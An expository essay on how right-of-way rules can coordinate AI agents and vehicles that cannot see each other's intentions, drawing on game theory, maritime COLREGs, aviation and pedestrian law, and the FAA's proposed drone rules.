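# Right-of-way rules for AI agents that cannot observe each other's intentions

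## What problem does a right-of-way rule solve?

A right-of-way rule settles which of several agents in conflict may go first and which must yield. For example, two driverless cars on perpendicular roads may reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. The crossing has room for one car at a time, and each car's software must choose whether to go or wait before it can determine what the other will do. The cars crash if both go, and if both wait, they lose time and face the same choice again. Sailors, pilots and drivers have long had rules for this situation. A similar problem arises when two programs need the same resource, such as a file that only one of them can write to at a time.

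The problem for AI agents is that they cannot inspect each other's internal state, meaning an agent's intentions, goals, urgency, beliefs or policy (how it turns observations into actions). They can observe another agent's approach behaviour, which is its direction, speed, braking and time of arrival. For a program without a body, the counterpart is the requests and claims it makes in view of others. A right-of-way rule needs a trigger, the condition under which an agent must yield. A very small game is enough to work out what a trigger has to do.

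### The crossing game

In the crossing game, two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes gets 1 and the one that waits gets 0. If both wait, each gets −1 for the lost time. If both go, each gets −10. The table lists agent A's payoff first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| A waits | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

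The exact numbers are illustrative, and their order matters more. Each agent does best when it goes and the other waits, second best when it waits and the other goes, third best when both wait, and worst when both go and crash.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. The crossing game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In the first, A goes while B waits, and in the second, B goes while A waits. In the first, A's payoff would fall from 1 to −1 if it switched to waiting, and B's would fall from 0 to −10 if it switched to going. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the payoffs give the agents no basis for choosing between the two equilibria.

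If the agents are alike and have no way to tell their roles apart, any reasoning that leads A to an answer leads B to the same answer, which puts both of the lopsided equilibria out of reach. They can still randomise. Suppose B goes with probability p. Going then earns A −10p + (1 − p) on average, or 1 − 11p. Waiting earns A −(1 − p), or p − 1. If either figure were larger, A would simply do that every time, so random choice holds together only where the two are equal:

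1 − 11p = p − 1, which gives p = 1/6.

The same calculation holds for B, so each agent goes one time in six. Both go and crash in 1/36 of encounters, both wait in 25/36, and exactly one goes in the remaining 10/36. Each agent's expected payoff is −5/6, or about −0.83.

Crashes contribute −10/36 to that figure and standoffs −25/36, so most of the loss comes from both cars waiting. Unselfish programs would help little. Suppose both cars ran the same program, designed only to maximize the pair's total. If each car independently goes with probability p, each expects −12p² + 3p − 1, which is highest at p = 1/8, where it is about −0.81. This is only two hundredths of a point better than the result with two selfish programs, because there is no difference between the cars that the program could use to decide which one goes.

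Now suppose both cars follow the rule that the car with the other on its right waits. At a right-angled crossing, only one car has the other on its right, and both can see which. The side each car arrives from is a public asymmetry, meaning a difference between the agents that both can see and that can settle who yields even if it doesn't affect what either gains. The cars no longer crash or get stuck waiting for each other. In every encounter one car gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5 if it arrives on either side equally often.

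Obeying the rule is also each car's best reply, even without police. The car that must yield expects the other to go, so its payoff is 0 if it waits and −10 if it goes. The car with priority expects the other to wait, so its payoff is 1 if it goes and −1 if it waits. But the two roles require different amounts of trust. Going is the better choice only when the probability that the other car goes is below 1/6. A car with priority should therefore go only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the other will yield, whereas a car that must yield should wait even if it thinks the other has just over a one in six chance of going. If cars yielded only four times in five when they should, a car with priority would do better to wait.

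### How an arbitrary difference can settle a conflict

Any two cars differ in countless ways, and it is not obvious why both should act on the same difference. The economist Thomas Schelling put a similar problem to people in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). When he asked respondents to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner they could not talk to, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When he asked where they would meet someone in New York City without prior arrangement, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. An option on which people's expectations of each other can converge is called a focal point.

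The versions in which the players' interests diverge are more like the crossing. If both players choose heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both choose tails, the amounts are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Of the 22 people in A's position, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's position, even though heads offered them the smaller prize. Schelling argues that an option that cannot coordinate expectations is not really available, so the disadvantaged party accepts the worse bargain because the other will expect it. At the crossing, the car that has to yield is in B's position.

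Schelling calls his sample unscientific, and the people in it shared a good deal of culture. He also stresses that what stands out depends on who the people are. Only someone versed in mathematics, for example, would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. So there is no guarantee that two programs from different makers will pick out the same detail. A designer can give them a shared choice by publishing a right-of-way rule, which works like a sign Schelling imagines on the wall, with an instruction for all the players to choose the letter R when in doubt. He argues that they would rally to R even if it suited some of them badly.

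The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built on Schelling's games to explain how people can have conventions that nobody ever agreed on. In one case similar to the crossing, a telephone call breaks off, and the two speakers reconnect only if one calls while the other waits. They must do different things if the available actions are "call back" and "don't", but they do the same thing if the action is "call back if and only if you were the original caller". Lewis points out that whether their actions are the same depends on how one describes them. This matters in practice for machines because two copies of one program can run the same instruction and still behave in opposite ways, provided that the instruction refers to a difference between them.

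A convention, in this tradition, is a pattern of behaviour that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. Lewis's stricter definition requires that if all but one conform, everyone prefers that the last one does too, that some other pattern could have served instead, and that all of this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy.

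The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) discusses an awkward case for Lewis's definition of convention, the contest known as Hawk–Dove or Chicken. An agent that backs down in this contest would do better if its rival backed down too, so even a stable pattern of who backs down fails Lewis's condition that each agent prefer the other to conform. The crossing game meets that condition because a standoff hurts both cars. The waiting car gets 0 if the other goes and −1 if both wait, so it does better when the other car uses its priority.

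None of this requires the agents to reason. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) models animals in conflict over something worth V, where an escalated fight risks an injury, which is a loss of D. It looks for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning that once a whole population has adopted one, no rare mutant does better. When D is larger than V and the animals have no roles, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/D, which is again a lottery. The paper then adds a difference that affects neither the prize nor the likely winner of a fight, such as which animal found the resource first. Game theorists call this an uncorrelated asymmetry. With this difference, the lottery is no longer stable, but two opposite rules are. Under one, the animal that came first escalates and the latecomer retreats. Under the other, the latecomer escalates and the first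 animal retreats.

Maynard Smith and Parker doubt that any real difference between contestants is wholly uncorrelated with stakes or strength, but they wanted to show that a contest can end peacefully even when neither differs. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) wrote that it is "almost as if animals could toss a coin". He added that biologists had gone to great lengths to show that owners value their territory more than intruders do. He said this is sometimes true but usually irrelevant, since ownership would settle the contest anyway.

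Two conditions limit the result. First, both contestants must know which role they hold. In the 1976 models, fights return when information about the asymmetry is imperfect, which is why misread triggers matter so much in practice. Second, according to Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, such a rule is stable only if fighting is damaging enough. In the crossing game, the damage is the −10 payoff each agent gets when both go. If that payoff were slightly more than 0, the agent with the duty to yield would do better to go anyway. A collision between cars is damaging enough to prevent this, but a clash between programs may not be. If two programs clash over a shared record and each only has to make a quick retry, pushing ahead could be better than yielding, and a convention would then need an added penalty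 to remain stable.

Robert Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) gives the most general statement of the idea. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device picks a combination of actions and signals to each player only that player's own action. No player gains by deviating as long as the others follow their signals. The standard example is a traffic light, which signals "go" to one road and "wait" to the other. The side each car arrives from can serve as the same kind of signal, without a traffic light.

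Yielding must still be an agent's best choice after it learns that it must yield under the right-of-way rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker condition, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, under which agents would accept the rule beforehand but might want to disobey once they hear their instruction. That condition would be little use at a crossing, where each car can see its role before it acts.

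In some games, private suggestions can give players a higher average payoff than a public coin toss. Aumann gives a version of Chicken in which both players get 6 if both hold back, while a lone aggressor gets 7 and the other player gets 2. Independent randomising gives each player 4⅔ on average, and a public coin toss between the two equilibria in which only one player holds back gives 4½. Private suggestions that make those two outcomes and mutual restraint equally likely give 5. No such gain is possible in the crossing game. If both cars hold back, the result is a standoff, and the two payoffs never add up to more than 1, so an even-handed rule that always sends exactly one car already achieves the maximum.

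Aumann's main theorem applies to agents that cannot inspect each other. If all players start from the same prior probabilities and each maximises its expected payoff given its information, their play is a correlated equilibrium, even though they do not in general know how the others are playing. However, systems with different training may not share a prior. The lottery that crashes one time in 36 is also a correlated equilibrium, so rational play is compatible with any average payoff from −0.83 to 0.5. How well the cars do within that range depends on whether they have a public asymmetry and use it in the same way.

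### What one agent cannot see in another

"Internal state" covers several things, and they cause different problems for a right-of-way rule. One is where the other agent is heading. If a car is about to turn off before the crossing, there is no conflict and nobody needs to wait. But when agents can't observe each other's planned routes, the rule has to apply to every apparent conflict, and some of the waiting will be unnecessary. This is probably the least serious gap in knowledge, at least between vehicles, because a vehicle's motion eventually reveals its route, whereas a program's next request may come without warning.

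Agents can also differ in how much they need to go first. Suppose that going alone is worth 9 to one car, perhaps because it carries a patient, and 1 to the other. An arbitrary rule sends the urgent car first only half the time, so the pair's total averages 5 when it could have been 9. The urgent car also has more reason to disobey the rule. It should wait only if it thinks the other car is at least 50% likely to go, whereas an ordinary car should wait if that chance is at least one in six. But a rule can't depend on a need that other agents can't see. Maynard Smith and Parker make the same point about size: if neither animal has any information about which is larger, the difference cannot affect their strategies. An agent can announce its urgency, but others then have to decide whether to believe it.

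What policy the other agent follows is, I think it is fair to say, the most dangerous thing not to know.

Suppose one car yields to traffic on its right and the other yields to traffic on its left. Either convention would work if both cars followed it. But when the right-yielding car has the other on its right, both wait, and when it has the other on its left, both go. If the two cases are equally common, each car averages a payoff of −5.5, far below the −0.83 it would get with no rule. The value of a rule therefore depends on how much reason each agent has to expect the other to follow the same one. Since a car cannot observe the policy of an approaching car, that reason has to come from elsewhere, such as a law that binds every manufacturer or a long record of past encounters.

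Being hard to read can even be an advantage. In one of Schelling's map puzzles, two people, A and B, had to meet without communicating. Only A knew where the other was, and both knew this. Most of the B's stayed put, and virtually all the A's walked the whole way. If that pattern carried over to machines, the agent that sees more would yield more, and makers would have a motive to keep their agents hard to read.

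### The tests for a rule

Safety means that a collision or its equivalent never happens. It is easy to achieve on its own, since two agents that always wait never collide. But those agents are in deadlock, a state in which every agent waits for another and none proceeds, and at −1 per encounter they do worse than the lottery. A rule therefore also needs liveness, which means that every agent eventually gets to proceed.

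Both properties depend on the two agents agreeing about who yields, even though each works from its own position and sensors. Schelling's puzzles suggest that a unique cue helps. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Extra detail can hurt. When Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without talking, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added family size, spending habits and other facts, most fell back on an equal split. These are small samples of people, but they give some reason to doubt that a trigger that weighs many relevant features will coordinate agents better than a crude one.

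A rule should also resist manipulation, so that an agent cannot win priority by faking or altering the trigger. When funnel-web spiders compete for a web, they first vibrate it, which reveals any difference in mass, and the lighter spider retreats. Maynard Smith reports that gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it the winner. The spiders' rule prevents fights well enough, but it can be manipulated because it depends on apparent weight.

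The last test is fairness. The average of 0.5 assumed that each car is favoured half the time. If the trigger were something fixed, such as a vehicle's size, one agent would always get 1 and the other 0. A shared coin toss, or anything that works like one, avoids this. But an unfair rule can last, because 0 is still better than −0.83, so agents' obedience to a rule is not evidence that it treats them fairly. Schelling describes a bystander who steps into a jammed intersection and directs traffic. Even the drivers he treats worst gain enough to follow him. He adds that the white line down the middle of a road could probably be well off centre before drivers on the narrow side gained anything by ignoring it.

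## Which observable features can trigger a duty to yield?

A trigger shows that two agents are in conflict and which of them must yield. In the crossing game, it only has to show which car must yield, because both cars are already at the crossing. Ships and aircraft travel in open space, so each crew first has to work out from the other craft's movement whether their paths will meet.

The law already bases duties to yield on relative position, order of arrival, approach behaviour, displayed status and broadcast signals. Legislators wrote nearly all of these triggers for people, but the same criteria determine whether a trigger would suit machines. Both agents should be able to observe it and interpret it the same way, it should be hard to fake, and it should settle which agent must yield while that agent still has time to do so.

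### How a crew recognises a collision risk

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) apply to all vessels on the high seas. NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 4, Navigation Rules* (2022) sets them out beside the American rules for inland waters. Under Rule 7, a crew must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel (its direction, measured from north) does not appreciably change.

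Suppose ship A is heading north and ship B west, each at 10 knots and one nautical mile from the point where their courses cross. B lies on a bearing of 45° from A. Three minutes later, each ship has covered half a mile, the distance between them has halved, and B still bears 45°. After another three minutes they collide. Whatever their courses and speeds, as long as both ships hold them, B moves in a straight line relative to A. The bearing stays constant only if that line runs through A, so a steady bearing at a shrinking distance means that the ships will meet.

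Each crew can check whether the direction to the other stays steady without knowing where the other is going. Both crews get the same result because they are looking along the same line from opposite ends.

A steady bearing indicates danger more reliably than a changing bearing indicates safety. If B travels at 12 knots instead of 10, its bearing moves from 45° to about 39° in three minutes, yet it passes only about 240 metres from A, which is less than the length of the largest container ships. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision may exist even when the bearing changes appreciably, particularly near a very large vessel or a tow, or at close range. Crews must assume the risk exists if they have any doubt, and must not rely on scanty information, especially from radar.

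The test assumes that both ships will keep their present course and speed, so it raises a false alarm whenever one is about to turn away. A trigger that doesn't depend on hidden plans can't avoid these false alarms, and they lead ships to manoeuvre unnecessarily. The method should carry over well to any machines that move smoothly through open space, but it has no obvious counterpart for programs, because their requests have no physical course to project.

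### Overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters

Once there is a risk of collision, the ships' positions and courses determine who yields. Under Rule 13, an overtaking vessel must keep out of the way of the vessel it is overtaking, whatever kind of vessel it is. A vessel is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam (more than 112.5° from its bow).

At night, a ship's lights mark the same angle. Each ship carries a green light on its starboard (right) side and a red one on its port (left) side, and each shines from dead ahead to 112.5° around its own side. A white sternlight covers the remaining 135°. A crew that can see only the sternlight therefore knows it is overtaking.

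Under Rule 15, when two ships under power are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and should avoid passing ahead. A ship crossing from the right shows its port side, so the crew that must yield sees a red light and the crew with priority sees a green one. Neither crew can change what the other sees without turning the ship or tampering with the lights.

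Head-on encounters can be resolved without a publicly observable difference between the agents. Under Rule 14, two ships under power on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. Because the ships face each other, these turns take them in opposite directions. This works because open water has room for both ships, whereas the crossing game does not have room for both agents.

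Trouble is most likely near the borders between these cases. Suppose A comes up behind B on B's starboard side, close to the 112.5° line. A must keep clear if it is overtaking, but B must keep clear if the ships are crossing, because B has A on its starboard side. The danger is that A's crew believes the ships are crossing while B's crew believes A is overtaking, so each expects the other to move. On B's port side the ambiguity is harmless, because A must keep clear either way. Rule 13 addresses the problem by requiring a crew in any doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is, and so to keep clear. Similarly, a crew unsure whether an encounter is head-on must assume that it is and turn to starboard. Rule 15 has no such clause because the overtaking and head-on rules already cover the doubtful cases.

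The other safeguard in Rule 13 prevents the vessels from changing roles. If A pulls level with B, its new bearing would normally make it a crossing vessel, and B would have to yield. But later changes of bearing don't count, so A keeps its duty to yield until it is finally past and clear. A robot designer would call this a latch, because the trigger sets a value once and later measurements can't reset it. Without a latch, two agents close to a boundary could swap roles several times as their measurements fluctuated.

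The yielding ship must also make its response visible. Rule 16 requires early and substantial action, and under Rule 8 a change of course or speed should be large enough for another vessel's crew to notice readily, by eye or on radar. A series of small alterations might also avoid the collision, but the other crew could not tell that the ship had yielded.

These rules still have local variants. On the Great Lakes and the Mississippi system, a powered vessel heading downstream with the current has priority over one heading upstream, and a vessel crossing the river keeps clear of traffic going along it. Two ships therefore need to know which waters they are in as well as each other's position. People can learn this from a chart, but if one machine's map is out of date, it and a machine from another maker would follow different rules, as when a car that yields to the right meets one that yields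 to the left.

### Displayed status, and needs that nobody can see

Rule 18 of the COLREGs ranks vessels by kind. A ship under power keeps clear of a sailing vessel, and both keep clear of a vessel that is fishing. All three keep clear of a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as required because something has gone wrong or because of its work, such as laying cable. The ranking largely follows how easily a vessel can get out of the way. For example, boats that fish with trolling lines get no special treatment because the lines don't restrict their movement. An overtaking vessel must keep clear regardless of its rank, so a sailing boat must keep clear of a tanker it overtakes.

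Some of these differences are invisible from a distance. A sailing boat with its engine running counts as a vessel under power, although its sails look the same, so the COLREGs require it to hoist a cone with the point downwards. The cone reveals the boat's status only if the crew is honest enough to hoist it. On American inland waters, boats under 12 metres are exempt, so they may give no outward sign of their status.

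Aircraft law similarly combines position with status. Under *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules* in the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, when two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude, the one on the other's right has priority. Pilots who meet head-on both turn right. An aircraft being overtaken has priority, although the text doesn't specify the angle at which overtaking begins. Between categories, a balloon has priority over all other aircraft, and a glider has priority over powered aircraft. An airship has priority over other powered aircraft, unless they are towing or refuelling another aircraft. A balloon's status is immediately visible from its shape, so it is much harder to fake than a status shown by a lamp or a cone.

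eCFR's *§ 91.115 Right-of-way rules* applies the right-hand test even between an aircraft on the water and a ship. This is encouraging for encounters between different kinds of machines, because the test requires no common design, only a shared space and a clear idea of which way is right. Programs have neither, but they could use public identity numbers instead, for example by having the program with the lower number always yield. This rule would favour the same program every time, whereas the side a ship is on changes from one encounter to the next.

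Distress differs from other kinds of status because it concerns need. In the American rule, an aircraft in distress has priority over all other traffic. Justice Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* are narrower, requiring a pilot to give way on becoming aware that another aircraft is in an emergency. This wording explicitly addresses the limit that section 1 described for urgent cars, because the duty starts only when the need becomes known. How much false distress this invites depends on the consequences for the caller, and a program that can label every request "urgent" may face almost none.

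### Order of arrival

On roads, the simplest alternative to position is order of arrival. Under section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver approaching an intersection yields to a vehicle that has already entered it from another road. If two vehicles enter at the same time, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. Order of arrival is fair in that it doesn't always favour the same vehicle, and a vehicle already inside the intersection is easy to see.

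Arrival order is least reliable as a trigger when two cars arrive almost together. Suppose one car arrives 0.2 seconds before another, and each car's estimate of the gap has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If the errors are normally distributed, each car gets the order wrong about 16% of the time. If the errors are also independent, both cars conclude that they came first in about 13% of such encounters. With a gap of one second, this would almost never happen. Giving priority to the car on the right in a tie doesn't solve the problem, because the cars also have to agree that they tied. One car may think it was clearly first while the car on its right sees a tie and claims priority.

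Programs can avoid conflicting records of which request came first if a single system receives all their requests and records the order. That record is the same for every program, however inaccurate its own clock is. Cars at an unmarked crossing have no shared record of who arrived first.

Where priority depends on arrival order, agents on the road can also change the result by racing to arrive first. The American landing rule has a similar problem. When two aircraft approach an airport to land, the lower one has priority, so a pilot could gain priority by descending. The regulation therefore forbids using the rule to cut in front of an aircraft on final approach or to overtake it.

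### Pedestrians: being on the crossing, waiting, or wanting to cross

Pedestrian laws rely on features that range from where a person is to what the person appears to want. At a British zebra crossing, drivers must give way to a pedestrian who has moved onto the crossing. The Highway Code also advises them to give way to people waiting to cross. Section 26 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), requires drivers to let anyone who recognisably wants to use the crossing do so. Drivers must then approach at moderate speed and, if necessary, wait.

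Being on the crossing is the clearest of these triggers. Both the driver and the pedestrian can see it, and the pedestrian can't fake it without stepping out. But it comes late. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, assuming one second of reaction time and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian steps out closer than that, the driver has a duty to yield but cannot stop in time. The pedestrian also has to risk stepping out before gaining any protection.

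If the duty to yield begins when a pedestrian waits at the crossing, the driver gets more notice and the pedestrian can stay on the pavement until the car slows. But cars will also stop for people standing there for another reason, such as waiting for a friend, and lose a few seconds each time.

The word "recognisably" in the German wording makes the driver's duty depend in practice on what can be observed, even though the rule refers to what the pedestrian wants. A driver has no duty to someone who wants to cross but stands with their back to the road, looking in a shop window, because nothing reveals the wish. Someone who stops at the kerb, faces the road and watches for a gap looks like a person who wants to cross, whatever they are thinking. The driver can respond only to this outward behaviour, and a court that judges the driver afterwards has to ask what was visible at the time.

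Whether a pedestrian wants to cross is harder to judge than where they are standing. Two observers can agree that a person is within a metre of the crossing and still disagree about whether the person wants to use it. The pedestrian knows, but can't be sure that the driver has noticed. A rule based on intention is therefore more flexible than one based on location, but drivers and pedestrians can't rely on each other to apply it the same way. A driverless car would need software that recognises posture, gaze and movement, and two manufacturers' systems might classify the same person differently. Designers could reduce these disagreements by listing the outward signs that count, such as standing at the kerb and facing the road. This would bring the test close to the British advice about people who are waiting to cross.

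### Priority for aircraft that broadcast their position

Under current US rules, small drones must yield to all other aircraft, and their operators must keep them within sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The proposed rules include a trigger for yielding that depends on electronics.

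The proposal would partly reverse the duty to yield. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment, these drones would have "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to yield if the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position, was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or was in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Classes B and C), or if the encounter took place over the most densely populated areas. Outside those places, priority would depend on whether the crewed aircraft was broadcasting.

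The usual broadcast system is ADS-B Out, which transmits an aircraft's satellite position, altitude and velocity at least once a second. One drone operator told the US Government Accountability Office that a drone with a receiver can pick up the signal from a few miles away (*Transforming Aviation*, 2026). The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected the idea as too costly. Instead, it planned to set requirements for a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could use "solely to retain right-of-way" over drones (quoted in AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*).

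In Schelling's map puzzle, being hard to read was an advantage, but under the drone proposal, a pilot gains priority by becoming visible. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) reports that Reliable Robotics, which builds large uncrewed aircraft, wants more aircraft to carry ADS-B Out for this reason.

Pilots could not detect the drones the same way, however, because the proposal would bar the drones from transmitting ADS-B Out. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the proposal would instead require lights and a separate identification signal. FAA officials told GAO that large numbers of drones could saturate the ADS-B frequencies, and that the identification signal, Remote ID, was not meant to help pilots detect drones. A researcher who studied whether it could do so found that the range of compliant beacons varied greatly.

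Under the proposal, a pilot without a transmitter would have to yield to a drone that may be nearly impossible to see. In its comments on the proposal, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study of aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. In every case modelled, a pilot's chance of detecting a small drone was far below 50%, and for drones like those hobbyists use it was well under 10%. AOPA represents pilots who would bear the duty to yield, and the study's results may not hold in other settings. Still, if the true figure were 10% and the drone had no way to detect an aircraft without a transmitter, neither would give way in nine out of ten encounters on a collision course, because the pilot, who has the duty to yield, would not know there was a conflict.

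If an aircraft's transmitter fails without the pilot noticing, the pilot still expects drones to yield, but a nearby drone receives no signal and continues. Hills can also block the signal at low altitude, and tests of portable devices found that their position and orientation in the cockpit could weaken it. In its 2026 notice, the FAA asks whether such devices can warn users when they fail. A warning light would help make the trigger observable to both sides again, because it would tell the pilot that the basis for priority was gone. It would not help when a working transmitter's signal fails to reach the drone.

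A drone that receives no signal also cannot tell whether the sky is empty, a nearby aircraft has no transmitter, or the transmitter has failed. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power one, and some police and military aircraft fly with theirs switched off. Before the FAA published its proposal, an advisory committee had recommended that aircraft without a transmitter yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that this recommendation did not account for the limitations of such aircraft. The FAA's proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that are not transmitting only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest approach would be for drones to use ADS-B with a second sensor, such as a camera, microphones or ground radar. Drone companies replied that extra equipment adds weight, which makes a collision worse.

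AOPA's main objection is that priority should follow manoeuvrability, as it traditionally has. Many drones can stop and hover, but aeroplanes can't. The crossing game only partly supports this argument. An arbitrary difference can prevent collisions just as well as manoeuvrability if both agents see it and yielding is feasible. But a duty to yield fails in practice if it falls on the agent less able to see or turn, even when both agents know the rule.

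More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received in 2025 mentioned right-of-way, and some commenters warned that different rules in different areas would confuse people. The agency reopened the question for 14 days in January 2026. On 3 December 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review, four days before the statutory deadline. The broadcast trigger was therefore still a proposal at that date, with no operating record to judge it by.

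### How the triggers compare

The table rates each trigger on the four questions. The ratings for machines apply to agents that have working sensors and no central system assigning their roles.

| Trigger | Can both see it? | Where readings may differ | Cost of faking it | When it settles the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of approach | Yes, in clear conditions | Near head-on and overtaking angles | High, since the agent must change its path | Early, on straight courses |
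| Overtaking | Yes | Near the 112.5° line | High | Early, and later movement cannot reverse it |
| Order of arrival | Usually | Near-ties | Moderate, since an agent can speed up | Late |
| Displayed status | Only if the display is visible | Missing or unfamiliar signals | Low for lamps and labels, high for a balloon's shape | Early |
| Broadcast signal | The sender may not know whether anyone received it | Failed or blocked signals | Low to moderate | Early, within range |
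| Pedestrian on the crossing | Yes | At the kerb | High, since the person must step out | Late |
| Pedestrian who appears to want to cross | The person cannot know how the driver has read it | Ambiguous posture or movement | Low | Fairly early |

Approach behaviour works well as a trigger when it is hard to change and both agents can measure it against the same space. Direction is therefore a better trigger than speed, because a car can change speed in a moment but can't easily arrive from another road. Programs would be different, because a request that other programs can see takes almost no effort to make or withdraw. In that respect, it is more like a lamp than a ship's course. A request is harder to fake if making it uses up something scarce or if a shared system records it permanently.

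### What misreading costs

Even a good trigger fails if the agents read it differently. Suppose the cars in the crossing game use a right-hand rule, and each independently misreads its role in 5% of encounters. They crash when the car with priority correctly goes and the other car wrongly goes too, which happens in 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, of encounters. This is more often than with no rule at all, since the lottery in section 1 produced a crash in 1/36, or 2.8%, of encounters.

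The cars are still better off on average, because standoffs become rare. Both wait in another 4.75% of encounters, and exactly one goes in 90.5%. Each car's average payoff is −0.07, compared with −0.83 without a rule and 0.5 with a rule that both read perfectly. But average payoff is a poor guide if safety matters most. The cars crash less often than they would without a rule only if each misreads its role less than about 2.9% of the time.

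Misreading also weakens the reason to use priority. A car that believes it has priority usually faces a car that will wait, but sometimes the other car goes because one of them has misread its role. With a 5% error rate and equally common roles, the chance of this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. Going is still the better choice, since that is below the threshold of one in six. If the error rate rose above about 9%, waiting would be better even after reading "priority", and the rule would stop being an equilibrium. The threshold falls as crashes get worse. If each car lost 20 instead of 10 in a crash, the threshold would be one in 11, and 9.5% would already be too high.

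All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If both cars rely on the same faulty map and both reverse their roles, the wrong car goes first, but they don't crash because they still agree on which one yields. It may therefore be better to give both agents the same measurement, such as a reading from a roadside sensor, even if it is slightly less accurate than their own. The 5% is also an average, and the rate could vary widely between encounters. Two cars at right angles will seldom confuse left and right, while two ships near the overtaking line might disagree often, so a test on typical encounters would miss much of the risk.

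### Why an agent in doubt should yield

Applying the COLREGs' clauses on doubt could lower the crash rate without better sensors. Suppose each car still gets a bad reading 5% of the time, but now recognises that the reading is unclear and waits. The car that should yield always waits, whether its reading is clear or not, and the car with priority waits in 5% of encounters. The crashes disappear, but 5% of encounters become standoffs.

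A car will not detect every bad reading. If it detects four out of five, then in 4% of encounters it detects a bad reading and waits, and in 1% it acts on a bad reading it missed. Both cars then go in just under 1% of encounters.

| | Both go | Both wait | Exactly one goes | Average payoff per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.8% | 69.4% | 27.8% | −0.83 |
| Rule, each misreads 5% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.5% | −0.07 |
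| Rule, four in five bad readings recognised | 0.95% | 4.95% | 94.1% | 0.33 |
| Rule, all bad readings recognised | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0.43 |

The trade is worthwhile because one mistake does much more harm than the other. The pair's total drops from 1 to −2 when the car with priority waits needlessly, but to −20 when the other car goes by mistake and they crash. One crash therefore lowers the total as much as seven needless waits.

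A rule to yield when in doubt helps only if the agent can recognise its own doubt. Software that reports 99% confidence in a wrong reading won't apply the rule, so designers would need to check that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. They also have to decide what yielding means for a particular machine. A delivery robot can stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, and two ships that both manoeuvre may turn into each other's path. The COLREGs avoid this last problem in head-on encounters by requiring ships in doubt to turn to starboard. If two waiting agents both remain in doubt, another rule is needed to determine which moves first.

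### When does an unmanned ship see another vessel?

The yielding rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters apply only to vessels "in sight of one another". When fog or heavy rain hides ships from each other, Rule 19 applies instead. Neither ship has priority, and both must proceed at a safe speed. A crew that detects another vessel by radar alone must determine whether there is a risk of collision and, if so, take avoiding action in good time.

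A ship therefore has to determine whether it is in sight of another before it can apply the right rules. Under Rule 3, as NOAA gives it, vessels are in sight of one another only when one "can be observed visually from the other". On a crewed ship, the officer on watch looks out of the window. An unmanned ship may have cameras that feed software, or a link to an operator on shore, but it is open to dispute whether either counts as visual observation.

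On a narrow reading, seeing means human sight. Rule 5 lends support to this reading by requiring a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all available means. A camera would then belong with radar among the additional means, and an unmanned ship with no human observer could not keep a proper lookout. A functional reading is based on the lookout's purpose, which is to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. On that reading, a camera that captures what an officer would see would be enough, perhaps only if a person on shore watches the picture, or perhaps even if software alone analyses it.

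Detecting a ship by radar is less likely to count as having it in sight than detecting it by camera. Rule 19 has separate provisions for a vessel detected "by radar alone", which would make little sense if radar detection already put two ships in sight of each other. Rule 7 still requires crews to use any working radar to judge collision risk. A crew can therefore learn of a conflict by radar, but the rule that determines which ship yields applies only when the ships are in sight of each other.

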